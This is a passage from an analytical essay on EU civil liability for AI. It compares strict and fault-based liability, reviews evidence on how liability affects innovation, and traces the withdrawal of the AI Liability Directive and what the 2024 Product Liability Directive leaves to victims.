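A horizontal regime would apply the same liability rule to high-risk AI in every industry. Buiten and colleagues object that the risk depends on how people use a system. They expect litigants to argue over whether a product is AI and whether it is high-risk, because the answers would determine whether strict liability applied. The European Parliament wanted to list all high-risk systems and review the list at least every six months. Buiten and colleagues consider this burdensome and doubt that the list would add much, because cars and medical devices already have their own rules and most other AI systems do not pose enough risk to justify strict liability.

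If legislators wanted strict liability for diagnostic tools, Peitz and his co-authors would prefer them to add it to the rules on medical devices. Hospitals and producers already need to know which products those rules cover, and member states could keep the rest of their liability law. The authors acknowledge that a horizontal regime could adapt faster to new technology. For example, if the doctor had used a general-purpose chatbot not sold as a medical device, a rule limited to medical devices might not protect the patient.

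The AILD was horizontal, but it differed from the regime that the authors opposed. A draft text from the Council of the European Union describes it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims. It would have left fault to national law and let member states give victims more help than it required, so it would have disturbed national law much less than EU-wide strict liability. Buiten and colleagues also warned in 2021 that harmonised liability rules have limited effect while national procedures differ, and the AILD would have harmonised some of those procedures.

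Their concern about defining high-risk AI still applies, because the right to disclosure depended on that category. Hacker notes that the 2023 draft of the AI Act left self-driving cars out of this category, even though they can clearly injure people. But the authors judge harmonisation by whether EU safety rules exist for liability to complement, and the AI Act provides such rules across many sectors. Although the authors do not draw this conclusion, their test could therefore support horizontal rules on evidence even if strict liability remained sector-specific.

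### Were the 2022 proposals half-hearted?

Hacker calls the Commission's two proposals half-hearted because they relied mainly on disclosure and narrow presumptions. The patient would have had to pay experts to find a breach in documents written for specialists. Like some other scholars, Hacker regards the PLD as largely fault-based in practice, because proving a design defect means showing that the producer should have chosen a different design.

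Hacker would impose truly strict liability on the producers and professional users of high-risk systems that are not supposed to cause harm, such as medical AI. A patient would have to prove that the system's wrong result caused her injury, but not that there was a defect or fault. Hacker would apply only presumptions to systems that unavoidably disadvantage some people, such as credit scoring.

The main argument against this is the authors' general objection to strict liability, that it can discourage a useful activity. In the example of the 10,000 patients, doctors miss 500 tumours without the tool. If courts found negligence in 50 of those cases, the hospital would pay for 50. With the tool, the hospital and the producer could have to pay for all 200 missed tumours, even though 300 fewer patients would be harmed. Buiten and colleagues argue that relying on a proven AI tool should not cost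 a doctor more than not using it. Hacker suggests liability caps and subsidised insurance for small firms, which would reduce this extra cost but might not remove it.

Hacker's criticism is more persuasive on the cost of evidence. A lower standard of proof does not help a patient who cannot afford the expert she needs to meet it. Buiten and colleagues suggested shifting expert costs to address this, but neither the 2024 PLD nor the AILD, as Hacker describes it, includes such a rule.

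For medical AI, the two positions are also closer than they first appear. Buiten and colleagues would allow strict liability for hospitals if legislators chose it for that sector, while Hacker would apply it to producers as well. They disagree most clearly about whether a producer should pay for errors that no reasonable design could have avoided, which Buiten and colleagues think it should not. Under the 2024 PLD, a patient can still recover from the producer only if a defect is proved or presumed.

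## The record so far: innovation studies and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Whether producers should pay for errors that no reasonable design could have avoided depends partly on how such a rule would affect innovation. Buiten and colleagues expect the rule to encourage innovation in some ways and discourage it in others. They worry that strict liability may discourage useful activities, and this worry applies to innovation because a new AI system may lead to advances in other fields that its producer cannot charge for.

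Suppose a careful producer expects its AI tool to cause €10,000 of harm and to earn €8,000 before damages. Other people would gain a further €30,000 that the producer cannot charge for. Under strict liability, the producer would lose €2,000 and would not launch the tool, even though society would be €28,000 better off with it. Under fault-based liability, a careful producer would pay no damages and would launch it. If nobody else gained from the tool, the producer would still launch it under fault-based liability, and it would do €2,000 more harm than good. The case against strict liability therefore depends on the size of the benefits the producer cannot charge for, which the authors do not estimate.

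Start-ups are a further concern, because founders or investors who foresee a ruinous claim may never begin. Buiten and colleagues conclude that strict liability would strengthen the case for public support of innovation. They also quote the legal scholar Gerhard Wagner, who doubts that liability law is the right way to provide such support, because protecting firms from paying for harm subsidises dangerous activities.

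Liability can also be a "catalyst of innovation", as the authors put it. A firm that can be made to pay for accidents has a reason to invent ways of preventing them, and customers who know this may adopt its technology sooner.

The 2021 CERRE report also notes that driverless cars may cause deaths in their early years and prevent many more later, partly because the systems learn from experience. A rule that discourages early use could therefore lead to more deaths in the long run, but the people injured early on do not receive the later benefit. The report does not resolve how to weigh them against the people who would be saved later.

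Product liability law already protects innovators through the development-risk defence, which frees a producer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Buiten and colleagues expect this defence to matter more for AI, since a producer could argue that nobody could foresee what a learning system would learn. They suggested clarifying the defence. They also discuss requiring producers to test a system and then "freeze" it before sale, which would make surprises less likely but stop the system from learning in use. The 2024 PLD keeps the defence but lets member states exclude it for particular kinds of product.

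### Evidence from American manufacturers

Peitz and his coauthors support the idea that liability can be a catalyst for innovation by citing a study of medical implants whose main finding is the opposite. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines the aftermath of the 1990 bankruptcy of Vitek, the leading US maker of jaw implants. Many patients with Vitek implants sued DuPont, the much richer chemical company that had supplied the polymer. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. These suppliers earned little from implants compared with their other markets, and a growing number stopped selling to implant makers.

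The two economists compared US patents on implants with those on other medical devices, using applications from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the failure of those products would not drive the result. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell among US firms relative to foreign firms, which had easier access to foreign suppliers. This suggests that the loss of materials contributed to the decline, not only a general loss of confidence in implants. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall.

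In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not subtract the value of any injuries the change prevented, so the figure is not a net loss.

The evidence for a catalyst comes from earlier work that the same paper reviews. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large US manufacturers in the 1980s. They estimate that liability costs at the sample average raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, but that the effect was negative at very high levels of liability costs. However, they compared different firms at a single point in time, and firms with riskier products may have spent more on both insurance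 and research for other reasons.

In a 2017 study, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting declined in US states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. One explanation is that doctors who face claims want safer equipment. This fits Obidzinski and Oytana's result that making operators liable can lead producers to improve an AI system.

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied lawsuits against manufacturers themselves. They followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020 and measured new products by applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). During mass litigation over a type of device, which lasted about seven years on average, the defendant became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type. Competitors making the same type of device also cut back, but by less. Applications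 for other types did not fall, firms continued to patent, and new products returned soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during or after the litigation were also safer than earlier ones.

Part of the delay may have a legal cause. A lawyer can use a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective, so some legal advisers urge caution about redesigning during a lawsuit. This could be a serious problem for AI, where an update may be the quickest way to prevent another accident. The 2024 PLD reduces the risk by preventing courts from finding a product defective solely because a better version or an update appeared later.

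The same study offers rare evidence on how ex ante regulation and liability affect each other. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA collected some reports of device failures in a non-public repository. Galasso and Luo compared these with public reports and found that public information made litigation more likely. They also examined a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that federal approval under the FDA's strictest procedure takes precedence over state liability law. Lawsuits over devices approved this way then declined. Buiten and colleagues recommend instead that certified firms remain liable. The decline in lawsuits confirms that protecting approved products can remove much of the pressure from litigation, but it does not establish how safe the devices would have been if the lawsuits had continued.

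### From implants to AI

None of these studies measures innovation in AI, and none compares strict with fault-based liability, the choice the authors analyse. They concern American firms, which face punitive damages and mass litigation on a scale unusual in Europe. Patents and FDA applications would also not capture much of the progress in software, since a developer can improve an AI system many times without filing either.

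The implant study's findings about suppliers are still relevant to AI. Galasso and Luo suggest that large suppliers of general-purpose inputs may withdraw from risky markets, especially if their customers are small firms likely to go bankrupt, and they name AI as a field where this could happen. For example, a start-up might build a diagnostic tool on a much larger company's language model. If the start-up went bankrupt after its tool missed a series of tumours, patients would have reason to seek compensation from the model's developer. The developer could respond by forbidding medical uses of its model, which would hurt other start-ups in the field.

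Under the 2024 PLD, the maker of a component, including software, is liable if a defect in it made the final product defective. The model's developer would therefore be liable for a faulty model, but not merely for supplying a sound one to a careless start-up. Like the American law of 1998, this limits a supplier's liability for other firms' mistakes, although the developer might still have to go to court to show that its model was sound. The directive also lets a small software company get the final product's manufacturer to agree not to reclaim damages from it. This partly addresses the worry about start-ups without reducing what the victim can recover.

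The evidence gives some support to both halves of the argument, but a European legislator cannot tell from it where moderate liability ends for an AI company.

### How the AILD failed

Opponents of the AILD used the innovation argument even though the proposal contained no strict liability. In the European Parliament's internal market committee, the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski called for rejection and said that new legislation would harm business. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that a Spanish colleague blamed Europe's lag in innovation on its tendency to regulate. The closest American evidence is the finding about public failure reports, since the AILD would also have given potential claimants more information. More disclosure might well have led to more claims, but nobody has measured how that would affect AI development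 in Europe.

The Commission had published the proposal on 28 September 2022. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the file, discussions paused until the EU adopted the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission sent an updated version that matched the Act's final wording. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* adds that the update gave more responsibility to companies that deploy AI. The directive's supporters had still not settled what kind of law they wanted by September, when a study by Parliament's research service proposed widening the directive to cover general-purpose AI and recommended moving towards a regulation on liability for all software.

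Parliament's legal affairs committee was in charge of the proposal, with the German centre-right member Axel Voss as its lead negotiator. Voss planned to publish a draft report in June 2025, and the full Parliament was due to vote in February 2026. But on 11 February 2025 the Commission put the proposal on its list of planned withdrawals.

Kroet (2025) reported a week later that representatives of the political groups on the internal market committee, which had only an advisory role, had voted to keep working on AI liability. In May, however, the committee adopted an opinion that called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. The vote was 32 to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*.

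The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it in the Official Journal on 6 October (*Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). Parliament could still have challenged the decision in court, but on 3 December 2025 an overwhelming majority of its legal affairs committee declined to do so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, attributes the result mainly to opposition from the centre-right. Progressive members also held back because they did not want to weaken their case in another lawsuit.

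### The Commission's reasons and the replies

In the annex to its 2025 work programme, quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, the Commission gave "No foreseeable agreement" as the reason for the withdrawal and said it would consider whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič told reporters that some of the listed proposals had been stuck for years and seemed unlikely to progress. The AILD had been delayed partly by the decision to wait for the AI Act, since Parliament had resumed work on the directive only the year before.

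Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a more substantive reason. According to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025), she argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across member states. Her argument has some merit, because the AILD would have left many differences between national laws in place. But those differences remain without the directive, and so do differences in the rules on disclosure and presumptions, which it would have harmonised. Her argument therefore supports a more uniform law better than it supports having none.

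Bird & Bird report that the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei was disappointed by the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, which he saw as a setback for Europe's influence on AI governance. Voss warned that it would create a "Wild West" for AI liability. That is an exaggeration, because victims can still use product liability and national fault-based law. Voss had earlier worried that the directive overlapped with the new product liability rules, but believed that enough gaps remained to justify it. Reed Smith took the opposite view in *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg*, arguing that ordinary civil law and a Product Liability Directive that now covers software should suffice.

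Some commentators link the withdrawal to pressure from the United States. The Commission announced it during an AI summit in Paris at which Vice-President JD Vance attacked European technology rules. Mondaq's *EU Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive* notes that the speech singled out the Digital Services Act and the EU's data protection law. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have played a part, but says the proposal already had poor prospects. The speech probably came too late to change a work programme that the Commission adopted on the last day of the summit. Earlier American pressure may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone cannot prove that it did.

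The same caution applies to industry lobbying. IPWatchdog describes the withdrawal as part of a wider conflict between technology companies and consumer advocates, which is evidence that companies had an interest in the outcome but not that they caused it. The Commission dropped other long-delayed proposals at the same time, including one on electronic privacy, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was promising to cut red tape. That broader programme and the disagreement in Parliament can explain the withdrawal without any intervention specific to AI.

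### What victims can use now

The 2024 PLD is the main EU law on compensation for harm caused by AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so if a country misses the deadline, a patient there cannot rely directly on the new presumptions against a private producer. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

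Older products will remain under the 1985 rules for years. If a hospital bought its diagnostic tool in 2025 and the tool misses a tumour in 2028, the old law normally applies. A major software update in 2027 could change this, because the recitals of the new Product Liability Directive treat a substantially modified product as new from the time of the modification. Many small updates probably wouldn't, so lawyers may first have to argue about whether a tool's update history brings it under the new rules.

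The new directive also leaves out some of the harms that people associate most closely with AI. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses are not by themselves grounds for a claim. If a recruitment system wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, or a scoring system leads a bank to refuse her a loan, she has to rely on other law.

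Only individuals can claim under the PLD, so a small company that loses its customers because of a faulty AI system cannot. Nobody can claim for damage to property used solely for business. National law still governs claims against operators, such as the patient's claim against the hospital.

The AILD would have helped with many of these cases. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* describes discrimination as one of the gaps the directive was meant to fill, and companies could have used it too. But the rejected applicant would have needed a claim under her country's law. She may still have a remedy under data protection and equality law, which sometimes have helpful evidence rules. The withdrawal probably matters most to people whose losses fall outside those laws and to victims suing an operator.

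Meanwhile, the ex ante rules that were supposed to accompany liability have been delayed. An amendment to the AI Act, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The new product liability rules therefore apply almost a year before the first set of duties and about 20 months before the second.

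This weakens one of the strongest parts of the new PLD for the patient whose tumour the tool missed. Until August 2028 she cannot use a breach of the AI Act's rules on training data to establish a presumption of defect. She can still rely on the existing rules for medical devices, and a court can still order disclosure. But the Act's logging duty for high-risk systems will not apply yet either, so the producer may have fewer records to disclose. Until then, liability will have to work without much of the testing and record-keeping that Buiten and colleagues expected to make it more effective.

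### A proposal for strict liability

While the AILD was awaiting formal withdrawal, Parliament published a study that called for a much stronger law. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025) recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. Bertolini, who directs a European research centre on the regulation of robotics and AI, wrote it for the legal affairs committee. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*, the study concludes that neither the revised PLD nor the AILD dealt adequately with these systems. Its recommendation is closer to the strict liability that Parliament requested in 2020 than to the AILD, although Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes* presented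 the study as an attempt to revive the directive.

Bertolini shares Virkkunen's concern about fragmentation but concludes that strict liability would make results more uniform across the EU, as Buiten and colleagues also expected. Victims would also not have to work out whether the fault lay in the sensor, the software or the supervision, because a single operator would be responsible.

This is the kind of horizontal regime that Buiten and colleagues opposed. One of their objections has weakened since 2022, because the AI Act now defines high-risk systems and the EU would not need a separate definition for liability. But a single strict rule would still ignore differences between uses, since the Act's category includes both medical devices and recruitment software.

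Making one party responsible could also weaken precautions where several firms have to be careful, as in the earlier example of the sensor maker and the software firm.
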